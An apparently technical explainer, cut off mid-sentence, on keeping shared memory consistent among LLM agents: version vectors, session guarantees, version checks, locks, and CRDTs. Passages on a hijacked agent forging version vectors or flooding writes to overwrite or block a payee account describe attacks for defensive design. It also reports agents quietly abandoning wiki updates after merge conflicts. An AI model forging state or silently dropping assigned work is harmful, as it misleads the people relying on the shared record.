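In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) defined an order of events that does not depend on physical time. The system consists of processes, such as agents and replicas, that exchange messages. Event $a$ *happens before* event $b$, written $a \to b$, in any of three cases:

1. Both occur in the same process, and $a$ comes first.
2. $a$ is the sending of a message, and $b$ is the receipt of that message.
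3. Some other event $c$ lies between them, so that $a \to c$ and $c \to b$.

The relation $a \to b$ means that event $a$ could have influenced event $b$, not that it did. If neither $a \to b$ nor $b \to a$ holds, the events are concurrent. In a shared memory, reading an entry counts as receiving a message from its writer, so in the causal order a write comes after everything its writer had seen.

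### Why one number is not enough

Lamport also showed how to number events so that the numbers respect this order. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between events. It attaches the counter to every message it sends, and when it receives a message, it moves its own counter past the number attached. If $C(a)$ is the number of event $a$, these rules guarantee that

$$a \to b \implies C(a) < C(b).$$

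Every replica can put all writes in the same sequence by using a fixed order of processes to break ties, and each write comes after any write its writer had seen. A last-writer-wins store that used these numbers would always keep a clerk's correction over the old value the clerk had read, however wrong the clerk's clock was.

Comparing the numbers cannot show whether two writes are concurrent. A write always gets a higher number than any write that causally precedes it, but it can also get a higher number than a concurrent write. Suppose the clerk's correction gets the number 3. The research agent has a higher counter because it has been busy with other entries. Without reading the correction, it writes a different account number, and this write gets the number 8. The write could also have got the number 8 if the agent had read the correction first, so the numbers 3 and 8 don't show which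 happened.

No other way of assigning single numbers would fix this. If a smaller number always meant "happened before", concurrent events would need equal numbers. But if the research agent made two writes in a row, both concurrent with the clerk's write, both would need the clerk's number, and the second would also need a higher number than the first.

### Version vectors

Parker, Popek and colleagues used a list of counters instead in *Detection of Mutual Inconsistency in Distributed Systems* (1983). They designed it for LOCUS, a UCLA network operating system that kept copies of files at several sites. Their paper apparently introduced the term "version vector", according to *Who invented vector clocks?* (2023). Vector clocks use the same kind of list to order all events in a system. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches them to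 every message between agents so that monitors can check what each agent could have known.

A version vector has one counter for each site that holds a copy. This example assumes that each member of the purchasing team holds its own copy and may replace the account number.

- Write: the writer takes the vector of the version it read and adds one to its own counter.
- Compare: vector $V$ dominates vector $W$ if $V_i \geq W_i$ for every counter $i$. The store keeps the value whose vector dominates. If neither vector dominates, the writes are concurrent and the store keeps both values.
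- Resolve: a writer who has read all the conflicting versions takes the highest value of each counter, then adds one to its own.

The bank account entry might go through these steps:

| Write | Value | Vector [intake, research, clerk] |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent records the account | 4471 | [1,0,0] |
| The clerk reads 4471 and corrects it | 9020 | [1,0,1] |
| The research agent, having seen only 4471, replaces it | 6615 | [1,1,0] |
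| The clerk reads 9020 and 6615 and confirms 9020 | 9020 | [1,1,2] |

Both later numbers replace 4471, because [1,0,1] and [1,1,0] each dominate [1,0,0]. Neither of these two vectors dominates the other, since the clerk's is higher in the third place and the research agent's is higher in the second. The store therefore keeps both 9020 and 6615 until the clerk resolves the conflict. The clerk's resolving write has the vector [1,1,2], which dominates both, so a replica that receives either of the old writes late will discard it.

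The resolver adds one to its own entry so that the store can detect when two members resolve the conflict at the same time. If the clerk chose 9020 and the research agent chose 6615, their vectors would be [1,1,2] and [1,2,1], which conflict again. Without the increment, both versions would have the vector [1,1,1], and the store could not tell them apart.

The write rule is easy to break when agents are slow. Suppose the research agent reads 4471 and spends two minutes generating, and in that time its replica receives the clerk's correction, 9020. If the replica adds one to the vector it now holds, the agent's write gets [1,1,1] and replaces 9020 without revealing a conflict. To prevent this, the agent has to return the vector that came with 4471. Its write then gets [1,1,0], which exposes the conflict.

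A team with one central store may need only one version number per entry, because a single authority numbers every write. *Token Coherence* (2026), a protocol for agents that share documents, works this way by default. It also supports vector clocks for dependencies that span several documents.

### Which conflicts the vectors find

Parker and colleagues proved that version vectors conflict exactly when sites have changed a file independently and nobody has yet reconciled the changes. Simpler methods report false conflicts. One that they considered stores the times of a file's last two updates and reports a conflict if the copies differ by more than one update. If the clerk corrected an account twice on the train while nobody else touched it, that method would report a conflict, but comparing the vectors [1,0,0] and [1,0,2] would not.

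The vectors record a value's history, not its content, so if the clerk and the research agent independently write 9020, their vectors conflict even though the values match. The store can compare the two values and drop the duplicate, which is safe for an account number but not for a budget. In an example from Parker and colleagues, two sites each reduce a bank balance of 20 million dollars to zero. The copies match, but if both reductions were withdrawals, the bank has paid out the money twice.

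Keeping a separate vector for each entry also misses conflicts that span two entries. For example, the clerk might remove a supplier while the payments agent places an order with it. Each entry has only one new version, so no vectors conflict. A single vector covering both entries would catch this, but it would also report conflicts between unrelated changes.

Two writers may also create different items under the same name, as the two instances of Claude Code did with migration 267. To detect this, LOCUS gave each file a permanent identifier, such as the time and site of its creation. Files with the same name but different identifiers have no common history, so comparing their version counts is meaningless.

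Once the store has found a conflict, it needs a rule for reads that happen before anyone resolves it. Parker and colleagues warn that if the data stays accessible, the system has to pick a version to show, and a wrong value may spread. The purchasing team's store could show both account numbers to the clerk and withhold both from the payments agent.

### What a reader can rely on

Suppose the clerk changes the account to 9020 and then adds a case note: "Account checked, pay the outstanding invoice." If the note reaches the payments agent's replica before the new number does, the agent pays the old account, 4471. Causal consistency prevents this by guaranteeing that if one operation happens before another, anyone who sees the second has also seen the first. A replica can meet this guarantee by holding the note back until the account change arrives, as long as the note carries a record of the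 earlier write.

Bayou, a replicated store that Xerox PARC developed for mobile computers, provided four narrower guarantees, called session guarantees. A session is one client's sequence of reads and writes, possibly on several replicas.

| Guarantee | Promise | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | A read reflects the session's earlier writes | The clerk saves 9020, switches computers and sees 4471 |
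| Monotonic reads | Later reads never go back to an older state | The payments agent reads 9020 from one replica and then 4471 from another |
| Monotonic writes | Every replica applies the session's writes in order | The clerk makes two corrections, and a replica applies the first one last |
| Writes follow reads | A write reaches a replica only after the writes its writer had read | A reply to a case note appears without the note |

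To enforce session guarantees, the client's software keeps two vectors, one for the writes the session has made and one for the writes it has read. Before a read or write, it checks that the replica's vector dominates the one the guarantee requires. If no reachable replica is recent enough, the software reports that it cannot meet the guarantee. An agent's session should last at least as long as its task, since starting a new session for every tool call would lose the record of what the agent had already read. *S-Bus* compares its server's log of what each agent has read to these guarantees.

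These promises are hard to implement. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) tested the best of 100 attempts by the coding agent Codex. In a test scenario with several clients, Codex's code passed for read your writes and monotonic writes but failed for monotonic reads and full causal consistency. Codex had used textbook patterns, including vector clocks, that did not meet the specifications.

A causally consistent reader can still be out of date. If neither the clerk's note nor the new account number has reached the payments agent, the agent can read 4471 without violating any of these guarantees. Causal order also doesn't determine which of two concurrent values is right, and it may not expose a false one. If a hijacked intake agent reads the clerk's 9020 at [1,1,2] and replaces it with an attacker's number, the vector becomes [2,1,2] and the store treats the change as an ordinary correction.

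### Withdrawing a plan that others have used

Causal order also shows what to undo when an agent withdraws an entry. Suppose the research agent records a plan to buy a support contract, the payments agent reads it and sets aside 4,000, and the intake agent emails the supplier to accept. The research agent then realizes it confused two companies and withdraws the plan. If the store removes only the plan, the money stays reserved for a purchase that is no longer planned.

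Khan calls this a *causal cascade*. The anomaly occurs when an operation remains in force although the system has withdrawn another operation on which it depended. In Khan's model, each operation records its predecessors, meaning every operation whose writes it read, directly or through others. If operation $p$ is withdrawn, the system must also withdraw every operation $j$ for which

$$p \in \mathrm{preds}(j).$$

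Because each record already includes indirect predecessors, the system can find all the affected operations in one pass.

Khan tested this with live agents, running 200 sessions on each of three model families. In each session, a planner wrote a one-line plan for handling an ambiguous support ticket, an executor read the plan and recorded a result, and a supervisor decided whether to retract the plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 retracted no plans, GPT-4o mini retracted 15.5% and Llama 3.2 retracted 44.5%, for a total of 120 retractions. Khan then replayed each session under two systems. The baseline withdrew the plan but kept the executor's result, which left the anomaly in all 120 cases. The system that tracked predecessors withdrew both, and no anomalies remained.

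Both results follow from the design, since the executor always read the plan and the baseline never withdrew dependent work. The test shows that the method runs with real agents, but it doesn't measure how often cascades occur in deployed teams. The amount of work discarded depends on how often supervisors change their decisions. Overall, 80% of the executors' results were kept, but only 55.5% were kept with Llama 3.2.

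Some of the discarded work may have been sound, because reading an entry does not always change what an agent does. In a separate experiment, Khan reran agents that had read an entry while it was empty, this time with the value filled in. An agent reviewing a document changed its decision in all 43 cases, an engineer in 18 of 33, and an editor that wrote its text independently in none of 100.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the repair by type of entry. When an agent retracts a belief, the system revokes other beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It marks reversible tool actions for compensation, but does not carry out the compensation, and logs irreversible actions as leaked. For the purchasing team, this would mean releasing the 4,000 and recording that the email had gone out, so that the clerk could contact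 the supplier. Khan handles irreversible actions by cancelling dependent work before it has any outside effect, which requires the retraction to come in time.

A plan can also become invalid without anyone withdrawing it. Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, describe an agent that has the latest shipping plan and the latest customer requirement, which is a cancellation. The agent still ships the order because the plan was based on an earlier requirement. Their remedy, PlanFence, stores links from each plan to the exact versions of its inputs. Before a protected action, it follows the links and asks each input's owner for the current version. If any input has changed, it allows one new plan, then blocks the action if the inputs still do not match. In tests on 30 live workflows with five agents, PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, while an executor that checked only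 its own copy of the requirement acted on the stale plan every time.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

All of these methods depend on a record of what each writer used. An agent may read a supplier's terms early in a task, keep them in its context for 20 steps, and then write a plan without rereading them. If it does not list the terms as an input, the plan appears unconnected to them. Yu and colleagues note in their paper on memory architecture that dependencies between agents are usually implicit. On one workload, *S-Bus* could observe only 26.1% of reads within a single step.

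Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this gap by changing only the information given to the conflict checker from *S-Bus*. The checker detected none of 30 conflicts when one agent handed a plan to another without the versions of the plan's inputs, and all 30 when the handoff included them.

In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of agent runs in which one run met a requirement and the other violated it. In 65 of 79 pairs, deleting the links between actions and the information behind them made the two logs identical, so better reasoning over those incomplete logs would not help tell the runs apart. Restoring the links made 63 of those 65 pairs distinguishable again.

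The practical remedy is to record every entry the application places in the model's context, rather than guess which ones the model used. Chen and colleagues point out that listing too many inputs is safe, since it can only cause extra replanning or blocked actions. But the application cannot record information that arrives from outside. If the clerk tells a colleague about the new account by phone, the colleague's next write may depend on the clerk's, yet the store will treat the two as concurrent.

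### Forged vectors

A version vector is a plain list of numbers, and Parker and colleagues designed it to handle network failures, not dishonest sites. Suppose the clerk has already written 9020 with [1,0,1], and an attacker hijacks the research agent while the agent has seen only [1,0,0]. The agent can write the attacker's account number with [1,1,1], as if it had read the clerk's correction. Every replica then discards 9020 without reporting a conflict.

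The agent can block later corrections by inflating the clerk's counter. If it writes [1,1,50], the clerk's next 49 writes will lose unless the clerk has seen the forgery. This is less damaging than a timestamp from 2099, because a clerk who sees the forged version can replace it with [1,1,51]. The agent can also understate what it has read. After the clerk settles the conflict at [1,1,2], the agent can reopen it by writing [1,2,0]. If the store holds payments during a conflict, repeated forgeries like this could keep the supplier from ever being paid.

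An honest server can prevent these forgeries by building the vectors itself. It identifies the writer, adds one to that writer's counter, and fills in the other counters from its log of the versions it sent. If the server may also be dishonest, participants need evidence they can check themselves, such as a history in which each write includes a hash of the writes before it.

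## Stopping writes based on old data with version checks and locks

Version vectors reveal a conflict only once both writes exist. If the team keeps its memory in one central store, the store can often act earlier by controlling when a write takes effect. Under *optimistic concurrency control*, agents work without waiting, and the store rejects a write if the data it was based on has since changed. Under *pessimistic concurrency control*, an agent locks the data before reading it, and anyone else who wants to change it has to wait. Database designers developed both methods for work that takes milliseconds, but agents can lose minutes to a rejected write or a wait.

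### Checking versions before a write

The store gives each entry a version number and raises it with every change. A write then goes through four steps.

1. Read. The store returns the value with its version, and the application records the version.
2. Generate. The agent prepares its change without holding a lock, so others can still write.
3. Compare and write. If the recorded version matches the current one, the store makes the change and raises the version.
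4. Retry. If the versions differ, the store refuses the write, and the agent starts again from the current value.

This procedure prevents the lost update on the budget. Suppose the payments agent and the accounting tool both read 10,000 at version 7. The accounting tool writes 7,000, which creates version 8. When the payments agent tries to write 6,000 based on version 7, the store rejects the write. The agent rereads the budget, finds 7,000, and writes 3,000.

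The third step has to be indivisible. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) on a PostgreSQL database with 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or granting a role. In one version, the application checked the data and then wrote, and the researchers introduced a competing change between the check and the write. Unsafe writes got through in 45.5% of trials, the same share as with no check.

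The application also has to store the version number instead of relying on the model to repeat it. Zheng and colleagues had three small models include the version in their proposed actions. Sometimes a model gave the wrong number, and another writer's change then raised the entry to that number, so the check passed. This let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. Almost all of them came from one model, Phi-4-mini, which gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. When the software supplied the version it had recorded when the entry was read, no unsafe writes got through.

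### Entries the agent read but did not write

A version check on only the entry being written misses changes to other entries the agent relied on. Suppose the payments agent reads the supplier's account number, 4471, and the budget. While the agent is generating its output, the clerk changes the account number to 9020. The agent then subtracts the payment from the budget. The version check passes because nobody else has changed the budget, but the agent is about to pay the wrong account.

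To catch this, the store must check every entry the agent read. *S-Bus* does so without requiring agents to list their reads, because its server logs the version of each entry it sends to an agent. When the agent writes, the server briefly blocks other writes, compares every logged version with the current one, and accepts the write only if they all match.

Khan illustrates the method with a coding team. One agent writes a database migration and another writes tests, both from a shared description of a PostgreSQL database. Meanwhile, a third agent changes the description to SQLite. The first two agents produce work for the wrong database, but each writes only to its own entry, so a check on those entries finds nothing wrong. The server's log shows that both relied on the outdated description, and they have to redo their work.

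Such reads can be common when agents depend on each other's output. In another *S-Bus* experiment, four agents designed a data pipeline, each writing one component and reading all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 writes (92%) relied on a component that had since changed, compared with none of the 638 accepted writes with the check on. The experiment did not measure whether the finished designs were better.

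### Isolation levels

Databases describe how well they shield concurrent work from interference by *isolation level*. These three are the most relevant here.

| Level | Promise | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read committed | A reader sees only completed writes | Another writer replaces the value before the reader acts |
| Snapshot isolation | All reads show the store at one moment, and a write fails if someone else has changed the same entry since | Two writers read the same entries, then change different ones and break a rule that links them |
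| Serializable | The result matches some order in which everyone worked one at a time | A writer acts on a value that someone replaced in the meantime, if the result matches an order in which that writer went first |

Snapshot isolation allows a fault called *write skew*. For example, the clerk might remove a supplier while the payments agent places an order with it. Both writes succeed because they change different entries. A serializable database would stop one of them.

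Serializability would still allow the mistaken payment to 4471, because the result is the same as if the agent had paid before the clerk changed the number. That is a valid order, even though the supplier has not received the money.

Khan calls a write based on a stale read *stale-generation*. In Khan's example, a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and drafts a reservation. The user moves the trip to 21 June before the agent finishes, but the agent still books the 14th. Giving the agent a consistent snapshot does not prevent this error, since 14 June was the correct date when the agent read it. The store has to check that the date is still current when the agent commits the booking.

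That check should also cover agents that write nothing. When Khan ran teams of three agents on support tickets, stale-generation occurred in 33% of sessions without protection and in 3% under snapshot isolation. In the remaining cases, one agent read the first version of a ticket and passed its decision to the next agent without writing to the store. The system checked reads only when an agent wrote, so it never checked that agent's read.

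### What the log of reads can and cannot catch

*S-Bus* reports a large test of its own system and two databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, in which many agents wrote to the same entries. Together, the three systems refused 427,308 of 472,750 attempted writes and accepted none based on an outdated logged read. These totals combine all three systems, so they are not evidence that S-Bus is safer than an established database. The advantage of S-Bus is that agents do not have to declare what they read.

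The log contains only what agents fetch through the server. Agents often rely on entries they fetched in earlier steps, so the log covered only 26.1% of reads within a single step. Keeping the log for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the entries that agents reported using. But those reports were unreliable. In a sample from a related experiment, a language model judge rejected 32% of the reported uses and a human annotator rejected 49%.

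Keeping every write can also do harm. In the trials where checking and retrying kept all 40 contributions and last-writer-wins kept 10, the agents took a median of 131 seconds with checking and retrying and 38 with last-writer-wins. Keeping every contribution made contradictions more common in shared texts. For example, one agent might set the share of equities in a portfolio at 65% and the next at 60%. The version check forced agents to retry after a change, but did not make them reconcile their views. *S-Bus* recommends that agents take turns when they all have to write to one entry.

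The system also assumes that agents cooperate and do not forge versions or lists of reads. Khan plans to have agents sign their requests, which would show who sent a write but not whether its contents were true. Version checks, like version vectors, do not stop a hijacked agent from reading the current account number and replacing it with a false one.

### The cost of retries

The store rejects a write if a relevant entry changes while the agent generates, so the chance of rejection equals the chance of a stale read. If other writers change those entries at a combined rate $r$ and generation takes time $g$, this chance and the expected number of attempts are

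$$P(\text{rejected}) = 1 - e^{-rg}, \qquad E[\text{attempts}] = \frac{1}{e^{-rg}} = e^{rg}.$$

This assumes that changes arrive at random moments at a steady average rate. It also assumes that every attempt takes the same time, starts from scratch and is independent of the others.

| Relevant changes | Generation time | Chance of rejection | Expected attempts | Expected total generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
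| One every five minutes | 1 minute | 18% | 1.22 | 1.2 minutes |
| One a minute | 1 minute | 63% | 2.72 | 2.7 minutes |
| One a minute | 2 minutes | 86% | 7.39 | 14.8 minutes |

The average time needed grows exponentially with the length of a step, so short steps help a great deal. If the agent in the last row could split its job into two one-minute steps, each with its own check, it would need 5.4 minutes on average instead of 14.8. But if the second step never succeeds, the first step's changes remain in the store.

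The rate $r$ covers every entry the store checks, so an agent that reads many entries is more likely to have its write rejected. Slow agents also have writes rejected more often than fast ones. If the accounting tool posts an invoice every minute, it will almost always post one before a payments agent that needs two minutes can finish, and the agent may have to retry repeatedly.

Most systems limit the number of attempts per write. When 16 agents wrote to one entry in *S-Bus*, the store rejected 86.9% of attempts. If each attempt failed independently at that rate, only about half of the writes would succeed within the default limit of five attempts, and a write would need 22 attempts for a 95% chance of success. Real conflicts tend to come in bursts, so *S-Bus* advises at least doubling a limit calculated this way.

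A hijacked agent can block other agents by changing an entry so often that their version checks keep failing. If it changes the entry at random times, on average every five seconds, an honest agent that needs a minute between reading the entry and writing to it would need about 163,000 attempts on average. To prevent this, the store can limit how often each agent may change an entry, or give the blocked agent a turn in which others cannot write.

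Khan measured how many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) retries use in practice. In 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, between 2 and 16 agents competed for shared entries. Each rejected write added about as many tokens as one more generation, as the formula assumes. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o, where one agent planned and another carried out the plan, snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens. The test software rejected 5% of writes at random instead of waiting for real conflicts, so the 8% depends on that setting.

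Many teams may rarely encounter these problems. Khan searched 600 public records of multi-agent runs and found no cases of stale generation, largely because few of the runs had one agent read an entry that another then changed. But in a test workspace where three agents shared editable fields, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

### Locking before reading

The standard pessimistic method is *two-phase locking*.

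1. Before reading an entry, the agent takes a shared lock. Others can still read the entry but cannot change it.
2. Before writing to an entry, the agent takes an exclusive lock, which keeps everyone else out.
3. If another agent holds a conflicting lock, the agent waits.
4. The agent keeps all its locks until it has finished its task, then releases them together.

An agent must hold its locks from the first read to the final write. According to *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system for managing agents' tool calls, locks that cover only one call at a time leave the data unlocked while the agent plans, so an outdated plan can overwrite newer work. Each lock also needs a time limit in case the agent holding it crashes. A slow agent may try to write after its lock has expired, so the store should check at each write that the agent still holds the lock.

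Locks prevent an entry from changing while an agent is using it, but they do not make the entry correct. Suppose the payments agent locks the supplier's account number at 10:00:00. At 10:00:40 the clerk tries to replace 4471 with 9020 but has to wait for the lock. At 10:01:30 the agent pays 4471 and releases the lock, and the clerk's correction goes through. The agent's read was never stale, but the money went to the wrong account even though the clerk knew the right one 50 seconds earlier. A version check just before the payment, used instead of the lock, would have stopped it.

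Locks can also lead to *deadlock*, in which two agents each wait for a lock that the other holds. This happened when Lyu and colleagues added locking to the two agents that worked on the same cluster of servers. The repair agent's search had locked the whole list of services, so the other agent could not add its trial copy. The other agent had locked the bad software image by reading it, so the repair agent could not replace it. After about 16 seconds, the system stopped the other agent, undid its work and restarted it. The two agents took 53.1 seconds in total, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds they took when working one after the other.

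Ordinary programs can avoid deadlock by taking all their locks in a fixed order, but only if the entries they need are known in advance. *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a proposal for bringing database guarantees to agents, points out that agents often discover which entries they need only as they work.

Lyu and colleagues tested agents on ten workloads designed to cause conflicts. Under locking, the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 1.04 times as fast as when they took turns. Optimistic control did worse, forcing 0.95 restarts per trial, running at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns, and using 1.83 times as many tokens.

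Khan found lower costs on work where agents conflicted less. Locking raised the cost of a session to 1.6 times that of an unprotected one with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only when three agents processed support tickets. It added little or nothing on the other two workloads. In one of these, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document, and both locking and version checks discarded the reviewer's write in every session. The reviewer never redid it, so the low figure leaves out the cost of completing the work.

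Lyu and colleagues used workloads that were more likely to conflict than Khan's, and they made an agent restart its whole task after a conflict. In Khan's competition test, each rejected write required only one more generation. Optimistic control therefore works worst for long tasks that commit only at the end.

### Ignoring changes that do not matter

Many changes that cause a version check to fail are harmless. If the bank account is part of a larger supplier record, a new phone number raises the record's version and blocks a payment that is still correct. Storing the account number as a separate entry prevents this. The store can also check conditions directly, such as whether the account still ends in 9020 and the supplier is still approved.

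Zheng and colleagues compared version checks with condition checks. One of their operations releases a data snapshot that must have passed validation. An entry in the audit log changes the snapshot's version but not its validity, while a failed validation changes both. Across all 16 operations, version checks blocked the write after 80% of the harmless changes, and condition checks never did. The 80% depends on how many of the test's harmless changes altered a version number, so it is not an estimate for real systems. Neither check let an unsafe write through when the stated conditions covered the danger. When the researchers added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, the condition check missed all five.

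Agents can also judge whether a change matters. Lyu and colleagues built a system called CoAgent, which ranks the agents by priority when they start. All the agents then work at once, and their writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a lower-priority agent has already read, CoAgent notifies the lower-priority agent, which decides whether to repair its work. Each tool comes with a way to undo its effects, so CoAgent can reverse and reapply writes that arrive in the wrong order. Irreversible actions, such as sending a payment, wait until every higher-priority agent has finished.

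Notifications travel in only one direction because agents that correct each other could continue forever. If one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ and another must set $y$ to half of $x$, each correction would trigger another. With a fixed order, the first agent sets $x$ once, the second sets $y$ in response, and both stop.

On the server cluster, CoAgent finished correctly in 32.8 seconds, compared with 63.7 seconds under optimistic control. The second agent changed only the software image in its trial copy and kept the rest of its work. Across the ten workloads, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as taking turns and used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. That error rate may be acceptable for a draft report but is too high for data such as a bank account number.

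Yang and colleagues also suggest avoiding wasted work by interrupting a model as soon as one of its inputs changes, or by returning it to a state saved before it read the old value. They recommend that the store report what changed when it refuses a write, so that the agent can revise its plan instead of simply trying again.

### Keeping partial work

Databases normally treat a task's changes as *atomic*, meaning that either all take effect or none do. If a task fails halfway, the database rolls back the changes already made. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes Foundation, a product from the database company Chroma that drops this rule. Foundation uses many agents to build a wiki from a company's data and the records of its coding agents. Each agent takes a batch of material, searches for relevant pages, reads them and updates them, which can take several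 minutes. Rolling back would discard edits that were still correct, along with the reasoning the company had paid for.

Chroma's protocol, called Fission, works as follows:

1. An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when it first reads it. Seeing the page in search results does not lock it.
2. If an agent needs a page that an agent with an older batch has locked, it waits.
3. If an agent needs a page that an agent with a newer batch has locked, it interrupts the other agent, which releases all its locks.
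4. The interrupted agent's finished edits stay in the wiki. It tries the batch again and keeps its original place in the queue.

Steps 2 and 3 are a standard database technique called *wound-wait*. Agents only wait for agents with older batches, so they can't end up waiting for each other in a circle. An interrupted agent keeps its place, so its batch eventually becomes the oldest and no other agent can interrupt it. Fission's contribution is to keep the edits that ordinary wound-wait would undo.

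Other agents may see a batch of edits that one agent has only half finished. Escriva reports that giving agents a to-do list led them to make edits in a safe order, usually adding a section before linking to it, so the wiki remained usable wherever they stopped. An agent that retries a batch must also recognize the edits it has already made. In one case, an agent found that a page already had a section on a server failure and saw from the listed sources that it had added the section itself.

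An earlier prototype let several agents hold shared locks for reading. Interruptions became more frequent, and agents could not make progress by upgrading a shared lock to an exclusive one. The cause was probably the same as in the deadlocks that Lyu and colleagues observed, where several agents read the same item and then blocked each other when they tried to write.

Before Fission, Chroma tried Git, which lets everyone edit separately and merges the changes later. Escriva says this lost more finished work than anything else the company tried. Git compares text line by line, which suits code better than prose that agents keep summarizing and reorganizing. The agents also tended to give up when a merge failed. One wrote, "I'll skip updating the root page to avoid further merge conflicts." Of eight abandoned updates that Escriva describes, three followed repeated conflicts and four occurred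 because another agent had changed the page since the first one read it. In the eighth, the agent correctly decided that the update was unnecessary.

This is a company's account of its own product. Escriva gives no figures comparing Fission's cost or accuracy with the alternatives, and eight cases are too few to show how often Git would fail elsewhere. Whether it makes sense to keep partial work also depends on the task. An extra paragraph in a wiki is usually harmless, but if the payments agent reserves money and is interrupted before placing the order, the budget is wrong until someone corrects it.

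### What each design gives up

| Design | What happens in a conflict | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Version check on the written entry | The later writer tries again | Protection when other entries have changed |
| Version check on everything read | The agent redoes its work | Generation time, even after harmless changes |
| Locks | Other writers wait | Parallel work and prompt corrections |
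| Check of a stated condition | The agent redoes its work only if the condition fails | Protection against dangers nobody listed |
| Notification and repair | The agent decides what to fix | Certainty that it decides correctly |
| Fission | The interrupted agent keeps its edits and tries again | All-or-nothing changes across entries |

The purchasing team can use different designs for different entries. For the budget, the payments agent should send the store an instruction such as "subtract 4,000 for order 812 if at least 4,000 remains and order 812 has not been charged", rather than calculate a new total and write that. The store can carry out the instruction in milliseconds under a lock. The instruction works even if the agent's budget figure is out of date, and repeating it after a network error does not charge the order twice.

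When the agent places an order, the store should check, in the same step, that the supplier is still approved. Case notes need no version check if agents only add to them, and an agent that stops halfway can leave its notes in place.

For the bank account, the agent should check the version immediately before paying, but should not hold a lock during the minutes it spends preparing the payment, so that the clerk can correct the number at any time. The agent will sometimes have to prepare a payment again because of a change that did not matter, but this is much less harmful than sending money to the wrong account.

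## Merging concurrent writes automatically with CRDTs

Version checks and locks rely on a store that every writer can reach. If the clerk edits the approved suppliers on a train with no connection, no server can refuse the change or make the clerk wait, so the replicas have to combine their edits afterwards. A CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type) is a data structure whose concurrent changes merge to the same result whatever order they arrive in. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, worked out conditions that guarantee this. Each writer changes its own replica immediately, and the replicas exchange changes in the background. Developers pick a type with a built-in merge rule, such as a set or a counter, instead of writing their own code to resolve conflicts.

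### Merging whole states

In a *state-based* CRDT, a replica sends its entire state to another replica, which merges it with its own. The merge, written $\sqcup$, must obey three laws:

$$a \sqcup b = b \sqcup a \quad \text{(commutative)}$$

$$(a \sqcup b) \sqcup c = a \sqcup (b \sqcup c) \quad \text{(associative)}$$

$$a \sqcup a = a \quad \text{(idempotent)}$$

Suppose three replicas each hold one new case note, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, and the merge is set union. One replica receives the notes in order. Another receives $n_3$ first, then a state that already combines $n_1$ and $n_2$, and then $n_2$ again because the network repeated a message. Both end up with $\{n_1, n_2, n_3\}$. Commutativity and associativity make the order and grouping of the merges irrelevant, and idempotence makes repeated messages harmless.

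Addition obeys the first two laws but not the third. If one replica has counted three invoices and another has counted two, adding the counts gives the correct total, 5. If the second replica's count arrives again, the total becomes 7. A state-based counter therefore keeps a separate count for each replica, and the merge takes the higher value in each place:

$$[3,0] \sqcup [0,2] = [3,2], \qquad [3,2] \sqcup [0,2] = [3,2].$$

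The total is the sum of the list, which stays at 5. A second list can count subtractions in the same way.

An update must also survive the next merge, which the laws alone do not guarantee. If the clerk deleted a note from a set that merges by union, the next merge would bring it back. The overview *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, 2018) gives the full conditions. The possible states must have an order in which any two states have a least upper bound, the merge must return that bound, and an update may never move a replica to a lower state. A type that allows removal must therefore record removals as additional information.

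### Sending operations

An *operation-based* CRDT sends each change instead of the whole state. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) divides the work into two phases. In the *prepare* phase, the writer's replica reads its current state and creates a message. In the *effect* phase, every replica, including the sender, applies the message. Applying "subtract 300" twice gives the wrong budget, so the network software must deliver each message exactly once. Most designs also deliver messages in causal order.

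Almeida points out that CRDTs can support operations that don't commute, contrary to a common belief. For example, adding a supplier to a set and then removing it gives a different result from removing it and then adding it. Only the effects of concurrent operations have to commute, because causal delivery already puts the others in order.

### Strong eventual consistency

Both kinds of CRDT provide *strong eventual consistency*, which consists of two guarantees. The first is that every update eventually reaches every replica. The second is convergence, whatever order the updates arrived in. If $O_i$ is the set of updates that replica $i$ has received and $s_i$ is its state, then

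$$O_i = O_j \implies s_i \equiv s_j.$$

Almeida considers the name "strong eventual consistency" unfortunate, because "strong consistency" usually means that replicated data behaves like a single up-to-date copy. CRDTs don't guarantee this, so a replica can return an outdated value. "Eventual" refers to the delivery of updates. Once two replicas have received the same updates, they match immediately, without further coordination.

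### Notes, budgets and account numbers

A *grow-only set* suits the case notes. Writers can only add to it, and replicas merge by union.

A *counter* suits the budget, because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. But it applies every subtraction, so keeping the budget above zero requires the allowances described earlier. *Process-Commutative Distributed Objects* (Frey, Guillou and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about digital money, which ordinary CRDTs cannot stop an owner from spending twice.

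Counters become harder to merge if writers can also set them to a particular value. Suppose the clerk sets the budget to 12,000 for a new quarter while the accounting tool subtracts 300 on another replica. Preguiça describes one rule that ignores the concurrent subtraction, giving 12,000, and another that includes it, giving 11,700. The right answer depends on which quarter the invoice belongs to, and the merge doesn't have that information. A separate counter for each quarter would avoid the problem.

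For a bank account, the team can use a *multi-value register*, which keeps every write that no later write has replaced. If $O$ is the set of known updates and $\to$ means "happens before", its contents are

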